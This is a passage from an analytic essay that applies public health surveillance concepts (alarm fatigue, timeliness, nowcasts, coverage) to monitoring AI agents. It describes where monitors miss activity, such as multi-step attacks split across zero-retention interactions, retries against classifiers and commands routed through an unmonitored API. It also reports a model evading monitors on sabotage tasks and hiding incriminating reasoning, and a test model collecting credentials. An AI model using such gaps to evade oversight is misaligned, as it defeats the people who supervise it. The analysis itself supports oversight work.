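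The agency handled about 100 alarms a day by giving most of them only a brief check. An analyst scored each alarm on the size of the increase, whether it repeated a recent alarm, whether several data systems showed it, and whether it went against the national trend. Alarms with high scores usually went to a consultant epidemiologist, who looked at more data. Fewer than 1% of alarms have a recorded score from this second stage.

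Lake and colleagues did not measure alarm fatigue, and they could not have detected it from the agency's record because they had to treat the staff's decisions as correct, though they acknowledged that some may have been wrong. If a tired analyst had dismissed the first sign of an outbreak, they would have counted the dismissal as correct.

Smaller departments have trouble responding to alerts. *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response* reports that Canadian health units serving fewer than 150,000 people had limited resources to write response protocols and follow up alerts. In Ontario, only 36% of syndromic surveillance systems had a response protocol, according to *The use of syndromic surveillance for decision-making during the H1N1 pandemic*. England avoids some of this problem by having a central team assess every alarm and pass on only those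 that meet its criteria.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment is the most direct evidence on how people respond to an AI agent's requests for permission. Each of the 1,053 paid testers received permission prompts, one of which was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about the permission prompts.

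The testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier refused 89%. Anthropic also reports that the testers did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The decline is what alarm fatigue would produce, but it could have other causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have worked faster or had different tasks. The experiment also can't distinguish habituation from distrust or ordinary tiredness, because all three would increase over a session.

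Fatigue within the session also explains only a small part of the gap between the testers and the classifier. If the testers had refused 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, they would have caught about 179, far fewer than the 937 the classifier blocked. Most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. Perhaps they had already developed a habit of approving prompts elsewhere, or the prompt did not make the danger clear.

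The testers also had less reason to be careful than most users, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs. A developer might look more closely at a command that could delete a week of work. But a developer with a deadline might be less careful than someone who knows an evaluation is under way.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result in an announcement that auto mode would become the default. It chose "clearly dangerous" commands, which the classifier handles much better than the ambiguous requests used in independent tests. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the testers were inattentive or inclined to say yes.

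Even so, the gap is large enough that these problems probably do not reverse the result for obvious dangers. But the result does not show that the classifier is better than a careful expert. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably" a step backward for people who carefully review every action, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### What approval rates show

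Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work.

The 3% figure is weak evidence about whether users are paying attention. If only one command in 1,000 were unwanted, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them, more than the 97% that users actually approve. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. A company has to see how users respond to bad commands to know whether they are paying attention, so the planted command is more informative than millions of ordinary approvals.

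The 39% shows that users are willing to object. But a plan gives them much more to disagree with, and they may reject it because they prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous. Plans are also easier to understand than commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file damage by AI agents and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script it runs could do almost anything.

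Some products ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among the ways to reduce fatigue. It makes sense to ask for approval where people are more likely to think about their answer, but overeager actions are often ones the plan did not mention, and approving the plan would not catch those.

Fewer manual approvals do not always mean less oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something looks wrong.

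### How many reviewers a monitor needs

A company can estimate in advance whether its reviewers will be overloaded. In the earlier example, a monitor that checked a million commands a day at auto mode's false positive rate raised 4,000 false flags a day. At five minutes per flag, that is enough work for 42 people if everyone reviews flags for eight hours a day without a break and nobody takes a day off. If each person spends six hours a day on flags and works five days out of seven, the company needs about 78.

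| False positive rate | False flags a day | Reviewers, eight hours each | Reviewers, with breaks and days off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (auto mode's first stage alone) | 85,000 | 885 | 1,653 |
| 0.4% (both stages) | 4,000 | 42 | 78 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 19 |

If one action in 10,000 is a true case, the monitor also catches about 83 true cases a day. Each of the 42 reviewers would then read about 97 flags a day, of which about two are true cases. These conditions encourage distrust and make rare targets easier to miss, even though the reviewers have enough time.

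With only ten reviewers, each flag would get a little over a minute. The company might not notice a backlog, because people under pressure can clear a queue by approving things quickly. It should therefore track the time spent on each flag as well as the number waiting.

The number of flags can also understate the work of reviewing them. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* measures the burden of false outbreak alarms by the number of patient cases they contain, because investigators have to make calls and review records for those cases. One flagged account with 500 conversations may likewise take longer to review than 50 flagged commands.

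### Severity tiers and alert budgets

Hospitals often sort alarms into tiers, so that a life-threatening event sounds different from a loose sensor. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* notes that many hospitals have reduced noise by downgrading "crisis" alarms to "advisory" ones or silent messages. Others have widened the range of heart rates that counts as normal. This makes the monitor less sensitive, and hospitals have done it without follow-up data on whether patients were harmed.

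Tiers help only if staff assign each alarm to the right one. In the hospital Drew and colleagues studied, atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, set off a beep, although the manufacturer's default was a silent message. Patients who had the condition all the time were a major source of excessive alarms. Drew and colleagues recommend an alarm only when the irregular rhythm starts or stops.

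For AI agents, the top tier can take the decision away from a tired user. Auto mode now has "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside service. The classifier is designed never to approve these, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Lower tiers are riskier because a monitor can rate severity incorrectly. Codex's checker, for example, allowed some actions that it rated as poorly authorized because it rated their risk as moderate.

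An alert budget limits how many alerts each person gets. Ten reviewers who spend five minutes on each flag can handle 960 a day. In the example above, the false positive rate would have to fall below about 0.09% to keep the number of flags within that limit. The company could raise the monitor's threshold or rank the flags and review only the top 960, but either would leave some real cases unread. Reviewing a small random sample of the flags below the cutoff would let the company estimate how many.

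I know of no direct test of such a budget among the hospital studies, but there is evidence that fewer alerts get more attention.

 

Ancker and colleagues cite a trial by Baseman and colleagues in which the odds that people remembered a public health message fell by 41% for each additional message per week. They also cite a pediatric hospital that retired irrelevant drug alerts, after which the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell only modestly, from 93% to 86%.

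### Automatic second review and retries

A second automatic review can reduce the burden much more, as the staffing table shows for auto mode, though it wrongly clears some real cases. It also raises the PVP of the remaining flags, which should make human reviewers less likely to dismiss real cases.

Lake and colleagues tested something similar on England's outbreak alarms. Their simplest classifier marked 864 of the 67,505 alarms as needing an alert or monitoring, including 54 of the 62 that had led to an alert. But people had already done much of the sorting, because the classifier's inputs included the analysts' scores and whether the analysts had called in an epidemiologist. Lake and colleagues recommend using the classifier to support decisions, not to make them.

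Letting the agent retry after a block, as auto mode does, avoids most human review. If agents resolved 95% of the 4,000 daily false blocks on their own, 200 a day would reach a person, and two reviewers could handle them.

Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If the classifier blocks a kind of harmful action 83% of the time and its errors are independent, an agent that tries three times will get at least one attempt through 43% of the time. In auto mode, the agent has instructions not to work around a block, and a person is called in after three denials in a row, but the protection depends partly on the agent's cooperation. Retries are even less suitable for misuse classifiers, because an attacker can use each refusal to learn what to change.

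### Planting known cases

Planted cases can make reviewers more alert and measure their alertness. Many countries require airports to project fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and those who miss too many may need more training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on students searching for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the rare real targets when the researchers mixed in planted ones, and false alarms did not increase. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common. It was greatest for targets that resembled the planted ones, so planting data leaks might do little to help reviewers notice wrongly deleted files.

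Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including making people wait before answering. This suggests that a delay on the "approve" button would not be enough.

An AI company could plant ten known cases a week among each reviewer's flags. In the staffing example, this would double the number of real cases each reviewer sees, from about ten a week to about 20. With 42 reviewers, it would produce more than 5,000 test results in three months. The company could then compare results from the first and last hours of a shift to measure directly whether reviewers catch fewer cases as the shift goes on.

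## Timeliness: from the event to the action

A reviewer who recognizes every real case can still be too late to help. According to German and colleagues, an evaluator can measure timeliness between any two steps in a surveillance system. A company that says its monitor "responds within an hour" therefore has to specify when the hour starts. The hour could start when an agent deletes a database, when the monitor raises a flag, or when somebody opens the flag.

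### Two timelines

Buehler and colleagues use ten milestones to divide the time from exposure to intervention. The table lists them beside the closest steps for an AI monitor.

| CDC milestone | In a disease outbreak | For an AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | People eat contaminated food | An agent reads a hostile instruction on a web page |
| Symptoms | They fall ill | **Conduct begins:** the agent takes its first harmful action |
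| Behavior | They buy medicine, miss work or see a doctor | No equivalent |
| Data capture | A store, employer or clinic records this | **Log:** the company's software records the action |
| Data processing | The clinic codes its records and removes names | Software prepares the record for the monitor |
| Transfer | The health department receives the file | The monitor receives the record |
| Analysis | Software looks for unusual patterns | **Score:** the monitor rates the action |
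| Alert | The software signals a possible outbreak | **Flag:** the score crosses a threshold |
| Investigation | Officials decide to collect more data | **Review:** a person opens the flag |
| Intervention | Officials recall the food or treat people | **Action:** the company stops the agent or bans the user |
| Not included | | **Outside report:** the company tells a regulator or the public |

Measuring delay from exposure makes it possible to compare data sources. Medicine sales might reveal an outbreak before clinic records do, because people often go to the pharmacy first. But investigators usually have to infer when exposure happened from patients' accounts and the disease's usual incubation period. When people misuse an AI, there may be no clear exposure, so the first harmful message is the more practical starting point.

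AI companies have a big advantage in the early steps. A sick person may wait days to see a doctor, and a clinic may send its records only once a week, whereas software can log an agent's command immediately. The later steps can still be slow. Suppose an agent starts copying customer records to an outside server on a Monday morning, and the company scores its logs once a night:

| Step | Time | Since the previous step |
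|---|---|---|
| Conduct begins | Monday, 9 a.m. | |
| Log | Monday, 9 a.m. | Seconds |
| Score and flag | Tuesday, 2 a.m. | 17 hours |
| Review | Thursday, 2 p.m. | 60 hours |
| Action | Thursday, 4 p.m. | 2 hours |

The company takes 79 hours to stop the agent, and the flag sits in a queue for 60 of them. Scoring every action immediately would save 17 hours, while opening flags within four hours would save 56. If the company doesn't time each step separately, it might spend money on a faster classifier when it needs more reviewers.

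A queue can also make the measured time misleading. Suppose reviewers have opened 40 of a month's 100 flags, and the other 60 are still waiting. The company could report a median of four hours for the 40 opened flags, but the median for all 100 is not yet known because fewer than half have been opened. An evaluator should also count the waiting flags and how long they have waited.

### What a check before execution removes

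Some monitors, such as Claude Code's auto mode, avoid most of these delays by checking an action before it happens. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If they had run first, a reviewer who opened the flag an hour later could only have helped repair the damage.

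Auto mode is also designed to intervene at the step that corresponds to exposure. When the agent retrieves a web page or file, a separate check looks for text meant to hijack the agent. If it finds any, it adds a warning before the agent reads the content.

| Interval | With a check before execution |
|---|---|
| From the action to its score | Gone, because scoring comes first |
| From the flag to the block | Almost gone, because software blocks the action |
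| From the block to human review | Remains, though the blocked action does no harm in the meantime |
| From a missed action to its discovery | Remains |
| From the first step of a slow campaign to its discovery | Remains, if each step looks harmless |
| From discovery to an outside report | Remains |

The delay in discovering missed actions matters most, but the median and mean can hide it. Suppose auto mode misses 17% of overeager actions, as in Anthropic's test, and stops the rest immediately. If the company discovers each missed action after 30 days, the median delay is zero and the mean is about five days, even though every action that caused harm took 30 days to discover.

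The mean delay can even fall when the company gets worse at finding cases its monitor missed. If it never discovers half of them, their delays are left out and the mean falls to 2.8 days. A company should therefore publish the share of cases it finds alongside the time it takes to find them.

A monitor that runs alongside the agent, like OpenAI's for Astra, falls in between. If an agent runs a command every ten seconds and the monitor takes five minutes to stop it, the agent can run about 30 more commands. In the 79 hours from the earlier example, it could run more than 28,000. Whether five minutes is fast enough depends on what those 30 commands can do.

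### Late detection in public health

German and colleagues similarly judge timeliness by whether information arrives soon enough to control the disease. They cite a study of shigellosis, a contagious form of diarrhea, in which health officials learned of the typical case 11 days after symptoms began. By then, people infected by the patient could have infected others. German and colleagues concluded that reporting was too slow for effective control. The same delay might be acceptable for a disease that spreads slowly, or for data that officials use only to plan next year's budget.

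Delays can be long even when clinics have recorded the cases. *Malaria outbreak facilitated by engagement in activities near swamps following increased rainfall* (Katusiime, Kabwama and colleagues, 2022) describes the investigation of an outbreak in Oyam, a district in northern Uganda. Malaria cases exceeded the district's action threshold from the second week of 2019. The district health office reported the increase in April, and the investigation took place in July. In Acaba, the most affected part of the district, cases had peaked in mid-May.

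The threshold may help explain why nobody reacted sooner. Uganda compares each week's cases with those from the previous five years and sets the upper limit at the 75th percentile. In ordinary years, about a quarter of weeks would exceed that limit, so a single high week is weak evidence of an outbreak. Several high weeks in a row are much stronger evidence, but someone has to check the graph every week to notice them.

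In 2016, trainees in Uganda's Public Health Fellowship Program began doing this weekly analysis for the health ministry. *Uganda Public Health Fellowship Program's Contributions to Malaria Control Programs 2015–2022* credits their system with the early detection of 14 malaria outbreaks by 2022. But the system already existed when the Oyam outbreak began, so weekly analysis evidently did not guarantee a quick response.

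With Ebola, much of the delay comes before the surveillance system has any record of the disease. Uganda confirmed its first case of the 2022 outbreak on September 20, but investigators later traced symptoms back to August 8, according to *The geography of waiting*. Of 43 early patients, 26 had first gone to private clinics, which had poor links to the national surveillance system. In West Africa, the first patient in the 2014–2016 epidemic probably died in December 2013. By the time WHO received notice almost three months later, the virus had reached Liberia and Sierra Leone.

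### The 7-1-7 target

Public health agencies now have a simple standard for these delays, the 7-1-7 target. It gives them seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the responsible authority, and seven more to complete the early response. The response consists of up to seven actions, such as starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and warning the public.

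Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues applied the 7-1-7 target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda (*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, 2023). Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues did the same for 1,435 events in Thailand (*Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, 2026).

| | Five countries, 2018–2022 | Thailand, January 2024–June 2025 |
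|---|---|---|
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Responded within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| Met all three targets | 27% | 50% |

These results do not prove that Thailand is faster, because the five countries chose serious events that represented their main risks, while Thailand included every infectious disease event that met its national criteria and had usable dates. In both studies, fewer events met all three targets than met any single target. Thailand met each target for at least 73% of events, but met all three for only half.

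Separate targets also show where the delay is. In the five countries, officials detected the typical foodborne or waterborne outbreak within a day but took 17 days to complete the response. Outbreaks of diseases spread by insects and ticks took a median of 38 days to detect and four to respond to. Better laboratories or more training for doctors might help with these outbreaks but would do little for the foodborne and waterborne ones. Bochner and colleagues found that the most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not recognize or suspect the disease.

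An AI company could set similar targets, but it would have to change the definition of detection. Under 7-1-7, an event counts as detected when any source or system first records it. An AI company's software records almost everything immediately, so the detection time would nearly always be zero, even if nobody noticed the problem for a year. It is better to use the date the system flagged the case when evaluating an automatic system, and the date a person recognized the case when evaluating the company as a whole.

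The starting date is also hard to define. For a disease that is always present, 7-1-7 starts when cases rise a set amount above their usual level. For a new disease, it starts when the first patient develops symptoms. A company could similarly start from the first harmful action for rare events, such as an agent stealing passwords, and from an unusual increase for common ones, such as attempts to get around a misuse classifier.

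The time limits should depend on how quickly harm can spread. Thailand's law, for example, requires doctors and laboratories to report the most dangerous diseases within three hours, and officials to investigate within 12 hours. Watakulsin and colleagues found that 95% of events involving these diseases met the one-day notification target, compared with 73% of all events, although officials were slower to detect them. For an agent with access to a company's production systems, even three hours would be far too long.

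### Why recent counts look too low

Delays also mean the latest case count is nearly always too low, because some of this month's incidents will not reach a database until next month or later.

Suppose 50 incidents happen every month. People report 40% of them in the same month, another 30% in the next month, 20% in the month after that and the last 10% a month later. At the end of June, the database would look like this:

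| Month | Incidents reported so far | Share usually reported by this point | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| April | 45 | 90% | 50 |
| May | 35 | 70% | 50 |
| June | 20 | 40% | 50 |

The reported numbers fall from 50 to 20, although nothing has changed. The same delay could hide a real increase. If June had 75 incidents, the database would contain only 30 of them by the end of the month, which is still fewer than May's 35. Buehler and colleagues warn that delays make outbreak detection software less reliable for this reason.

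The last column is a nowcast, an estimate of the present from incomplete data. The calculation divides the number of reports so far by the share that has usually arrived by that point:

estimated incidents = reports so far / share usually reported by now = 20 / 0.40 = 50

The estimate for June is uncertain because it is based on only 20 reports. Even if the 40% is exactly right, the true number could be anywhere from about 35 to 70 by chance alone. The estimate for May is more precise, since most of May's reports have arrived.

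A nowcast also assumes that delays stay the same. Suppose a new law makes companies report faster, so that they report 80% of incidents in the month they occur. Fifty incidents would then produce 40 reports, and an analyst who still divided by 0.40 would estimate 100. Incidents would appear to have doubled, although only the reporting speed had changed. If reporting slowed, the nowcast would be too low.

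AI companies are likely to have this problem often, because they release new models and change their monitors every few months. An analyst can check for it by comparing old nowcasts with the final counts. If the estimates for recent months have all turned out too high, reporting has probably become faster. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends models in which the delays can change over time.

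A nowcast estimates how many incidents people will eventually report. It cannot correct for incidents that nobody ever reports, so measuring sensitivity still requires a separate estimate of missed cases.

The same calculation works inside a company. If reviewers usually confirm 40% of a week's true cases by Friday, then 20 confirmed cases by Friday mean there were probably about 50 in all. A manager who compares this Friday's 20 with the complete count for a week last month could wrongly conclude that a new safeguard is working.

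### Delays in the AI Incident Database

Abraham and colleagues measured the delay between incident and report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. The mean delay was 170 days for 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), the median delay after 2021 was one day.

These numbers make the difference look larger than it is, because one is a mean and the other a median. A few very late reports can raise a mean a lot without affecting the median. Abraham and colleagues fitted a curve to the vehicle delays that implies a median of about 17 days, which is still much longer than for deepfakes but only a tenth of the mean. This estimate is rough, because the curve predicts a larger number of extremely late reports than the data seem to contain.

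They also excluded records with impossible dates or delays of more than five years, typically 8% to 13% of the total. Without the five-year limit, the mean could have been even higher.

The median delay for deepfakes may be slightly too low because the data end in September 2025, so they include recent incidents only if somebody reported them quickly. The data miss a deepfake that appeared that August if journalists discover it only in 2027. This probably makes little difference when the median is one day, but it could matter a lot for an incident type that usually takes months to discover.

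Abraham and colleagues corrected the last six months of data on vehicle incidents and the last four months of data on deepfake incidents, because about 95% of the delays in each group fell within those periods. Correcting for delay does not make the database complete. Its vehicle counts matched California's official collision records poorly, even with time shifts of up to six months.

These delays mostly reflect how long an incident took to become news. The company involved may have known about it much earlier, or may have learned about it from the news. Distinguishing these cases would require a database with separate dates for the incident, the company's discovery of it and its publication.

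### What starts the legal clock

Several laws now limit how long AI companies can wait before reporting an incident to the government, but the limits apply only to severe incidents, not to every confirmed flag. California's SB 53 covers incidents such as death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model.

| Rule | Time to report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
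| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one occurred |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Usually up to 15 days, 10 for a death, and 2 for a widespread violation or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider, or in some cases the organization using the system, becomes aware of the incident |
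| California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles | 10 days | The collision happens |

The New York wording comes from the bill the legislature passed in 2025. The legislature later amended the act, so companies should check the current text. The EU's time limits are maximums, and a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. For the most capable general-purpose models, the AI Act requires only that companies report serious incidents "without undue delay." A voluntary code of practice adds limits of two to 15 days, which start when the company learns that its model was involved.

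Neither New York's 72-hour deadline nor California's 15-day deadline limits the time between an incident and its discovery. A company that discovers an incident after one day and takes 16 days to report it breaks California's rule, although the state learns of the incident within 17 days. If another company discovers a similar incident after 200 days and reports it the next day, it has complied, and the state learns of the incident after 201 days.

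The rule for autonomous vehicles avoids this problem because its reporting deadline runs from the collision. That is reasonable for cars, since a company usually knows when one of its vehicles has hit something. The same rule would be harder to apply to an AI agent that copies a password without anyone noticing, because a company cannot report an incident it has no way of knowing about, and punishing it for missing the deadline might be unfair.

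It can also be unclear when a company has discovered an incident. If a monitor flags a real incident and the flag waits in a queue for three weeks, the company might argue that it discovered the incident only when a reviewer opened the flag. A rule based on "reasonable belief" weakens this argument, but a single flag from a monitor that is usually wrong might not justify such a belief.

Abraham and colleagues propose reporting deadlines that range from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the least severe. Regulators could also require each report to include the dates when the incident began, when the monitor first flagged it and when a person recognized it. They could then measure the whole delay, even if the legal deadline covers only the last part.

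### When the monitor never flags

If a reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, it never starts when the monitor fails to flag the incident and nobody else notices it. A company with a poor monitor may therefore have a perfect record of reporting on time.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifier for biological risks did not run on a system that collected feedback from contractors, according to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026). The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. Someone had used a setting meant for internal tests, which turned off blocking and also the record of what the classifier would have flagged.

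Anthropic logged these conversations but did not score them at the time. The logs let it scan them later with another model, and people checked 62 conversations that the scan had marked as high-risk. They found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help. If they had, the misuse could have been almost a year old by then.

A later search can also miss incidents. In January 2026, a test version of Claude Opus 4.6 collected login credentials from real outside systems during a badly configured evaluation. *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first review, of 141,000 transcripts, did not find this incident. A second review, of about 481 million transcripts, found it at least five months after it happened. Anthropic has since expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to cover most other internal use of agents running on its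 most advanced models.

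## Coverage and participation: whose activity is never seen

Anthropic could search for missed incidents because it had kept the logs, but for much AI use, nobody has logs. This is a problem of coverage, the share of relevant activity that reaches a monitor. Coverage differs from representativeness (how closely the recorded cases resemble all cases) and acceptability (people's willingness to take part).

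A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. If a company reads a random 5% of sessions, its coverage is low, but the cases it finds should resemble the ones it misses. A company that reads 95% of sessions but exempts its largest business customers has high coverage and learns nothing about how agents behave inside those businesses. Acceptability often determines the other two, because customers who object to a monitor may turn it off or choose a product without one.

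### The surveillance pyramid

Epidemiologists picture disease reporting as a pyramid, with all infections at the base and reported cases at the tip, because some cases are missed at each step between infection and report. A *Salmonella* infection reaches a US health department's records only if the patient sees a doctor and gives a specimen, a laboratory tests for the bacterium and finds it, and somebody reports the result.

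Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, estimated the total number of *Salmonella* illnesses for 2019, including undiagnosed ones. They started with about 56,000 laboratory-confirmed illnesses a year and multiplied by about 39 to correct for missed diagnoses, which gives roughly 2.2 million. The correction relies partly on a survey that asked people with diarrhea whether they had seen a doctor and given a sample.

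*Nontyphoidal Salmonella Infection, Guangdong Province, China, 2012* gives figures for the individual steps. In a household survey, 38.6% of people with diarrhea had sought care. Hospitals collected samples from 45.3% of their diarrhea patients and tested 29.9% of those samples:

share tested = 38.6% × 45.3% × 29.9% = 5.2%

Only about one in 19 cases of diarrhea was tested. The share is probably higher for *Salmonella*, since people with severe symptoms are more likely to see a doctor.

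The multiplier varies greatly between countries. *Economic Effects of Introducing Alternative Salmonella Control Strategies in Sweden* gives 6.75 for *Salmonella* in Sweden, while *Food safety challenges and One Health within Europe* cites an estimate of 2,080 for Portugal and reports large uncertainties. If each country recorded 100 cases, these multipliers would imply 675 infections in Sweden and 208,000 in Portugal.

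Laboratory counts also miss a larger share of mild cases than severe ones. The US multiplier is only 1.7 for invasive *Listeria* infections, which usually put people in the hospital, but 53 for *Campylobacter*, a common cause of diarrhea. *Campylobacter* looks about 93 times as common as invasive *Listeria* in the laboratory counts, but about 2,900 times as common after correction. AI incident records probably lean toward severe cases in the same way, because a user is more likely to report a deleted production database than a deleted scratch file.

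An AI pyramid might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, apart from the 83% sensitivity from Anthropic's test of auto mode.

| Level | Events remaining | Share kept from the level above |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful events | 1,000 | |
| On a model that a company hosts | 700 | 70% |
| In traffic that the monitor reads | 560 | 80% |
| Flagged | 465 | 83% |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 325 | 70% |
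| Reported publicly | 33 | 10% |

Coverage here is 56%. To get the true total, the company would have to multiply its confirmed cases by about three, and a researcher with only the public reports would have to multiply the cases in them by about 30. The first two shares are the hardest to estimate because the company has no record of the missing events.

### Where AI monitors cannot see

The largest gap in coverage is probably the use of open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The developer receives no record of this use. Abraham and colleagues describe the same problem with deepfake tools, which users copied thousands of times from the code-sharing site GitHub. No company operates all those copies, so none can monitor or recall them all.

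Monitors can miss activity on hosted models too. Some business customers have zero data retention, an agreement that the AI company will not keep their prompts or the model's responses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated checks still run for these customers but have evaluated each interaction separately. A user who splits an attack into harmless-looking steps could therefore pass every check. OpenAI's employees also can't read the content afterward, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for review and legally required reports.

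Coverage can also depend on where a customer buys access. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. It remained optional for large enterprises and for customers using Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Administrators can turn auto mode off for their whole organization. A miss rate measured with auto mode on therefore doesn't apply to all use of Claude Code.

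AI companies' own employees use agents too. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic, mainly in custom or local setups. Coverage was very high, but the unmonitored traffic is not a random sample. Employees may use unusual setups for unusual work, so the monitored traffic may be poor evidence of what agents do in those setups.

### OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra

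In September 2026 OpenAI greatly extended its coverage of customers' agents. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra announced misalignment monitoring for all external use of the model that involves tools, at "significant compute cost." The company also said it monitors full records, including the chain of thought, for all internal development and use of Astra and similar models.

Monitoring a request does not always mean being able to stop it. Developers connect their software to Astra through an application programming interface (API), and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* sets out what happens with each type of request:

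| Type of request | Does the monitor read it? | Can the monitor stop the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that links successive steps | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Yes | No, but it can alert customers who have set up alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Astra can call tools only through the Responses API, so the last row does not contradict the claim that OpenAI monitors all tool use. However, a developer could ask Astra to write commands as ordinary text through Chat Completions, then have other software run them. The combined system would work as an agent, but this monitor would not cover it.

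Even complete coverage would not guarantee detection. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI has increased the share of activity that its monitor reads, but the chain of thought may have become a less reliable source of evidence.

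### Users who turn the checks off

The CDC guidelines by German and colleagues suggest measuring acceptability through behavior, such as participation rates, how quickly a system achieved them, and how complete and timely the reports are. They also list reasons people may not take part, including the time required, the cost, and doubts about privacy.

For permission checks in a coding agent, the simplest measure of participation is how often users leave the checks on. Anthropic published three figures for Claude Code in August 2026:

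| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 49.5% | Active command-line users who had created a rule to allow some shell commands without asking (as of June) |
| 62% | Users who had ever used the mode that bypasses permission checks, or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands |
| 25% | Interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed |

Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. If both are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run almost any code. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

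These figures overlap, so adding them would be wrong. The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once, perhaps for a harmless command. The 25% comes closest to measuring lost coverage, but it is a share of sessions, and a few heavy users could account for many of them.

Auto mode restores some of this coverage. It ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, so the classifier still checks those commands. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's computing costs, which removes one reason to turn it off. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because repeated permission requests were leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

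Making a monitor the default will increase participation even if users dislike it. A company that wants to know whether users accept the monitor should track how many later turn it off, especially after it wrongly blocks something. Wrongful blocks could make OpenAI's monitor unpopular because, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a task running through the API will stop if the monitor intervenes. A developer who loses several hours of legitimate work this way has a strong incentive to switch to a model with less monitoring.

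### Privacy

Surveillance requires people to give up some privacy, and German and colleagues consider protecting it essential to a system's credibility. They distinguish privacy (a person's right not to share information) from confidentiality (sharing data only with authorized people) and security (keeping everyone else out). Removing names may not be enough, because details such as age and location can identify patients when a table lists only a few cases. Records of coding sessions have a similar problem because they can contain file names, customer data and trade secrets.

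In June 2026 Anthropic put monitoring ahead of these concerns by requiring customers of its most capable models to let it keep prompts and responses for at least 30 days, even when they used the models through another company's cloud platform. Customers who needed zero data retention could use only older models. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the company dropped the requirement less than three months later, after businesses objected.

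Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. In the meantime, some customers can use zero data retention for their own internal applications. OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions without letting employees read them. OpenAI was testing it with early customers in August 2026. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem, while the customer gets the full alert.

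This is a sensible compromise, but it makes the monitor harder to evaluate. OpenAI cannot estimate predictive value by reading a sample of flags, because its employees cannot see the content. It could ask customers whether the flags were correct, but a customer who was misusing the model would have a reason to say no. An outside auditor who reviewed a random sample inside customers' own systems would provide better evidence.

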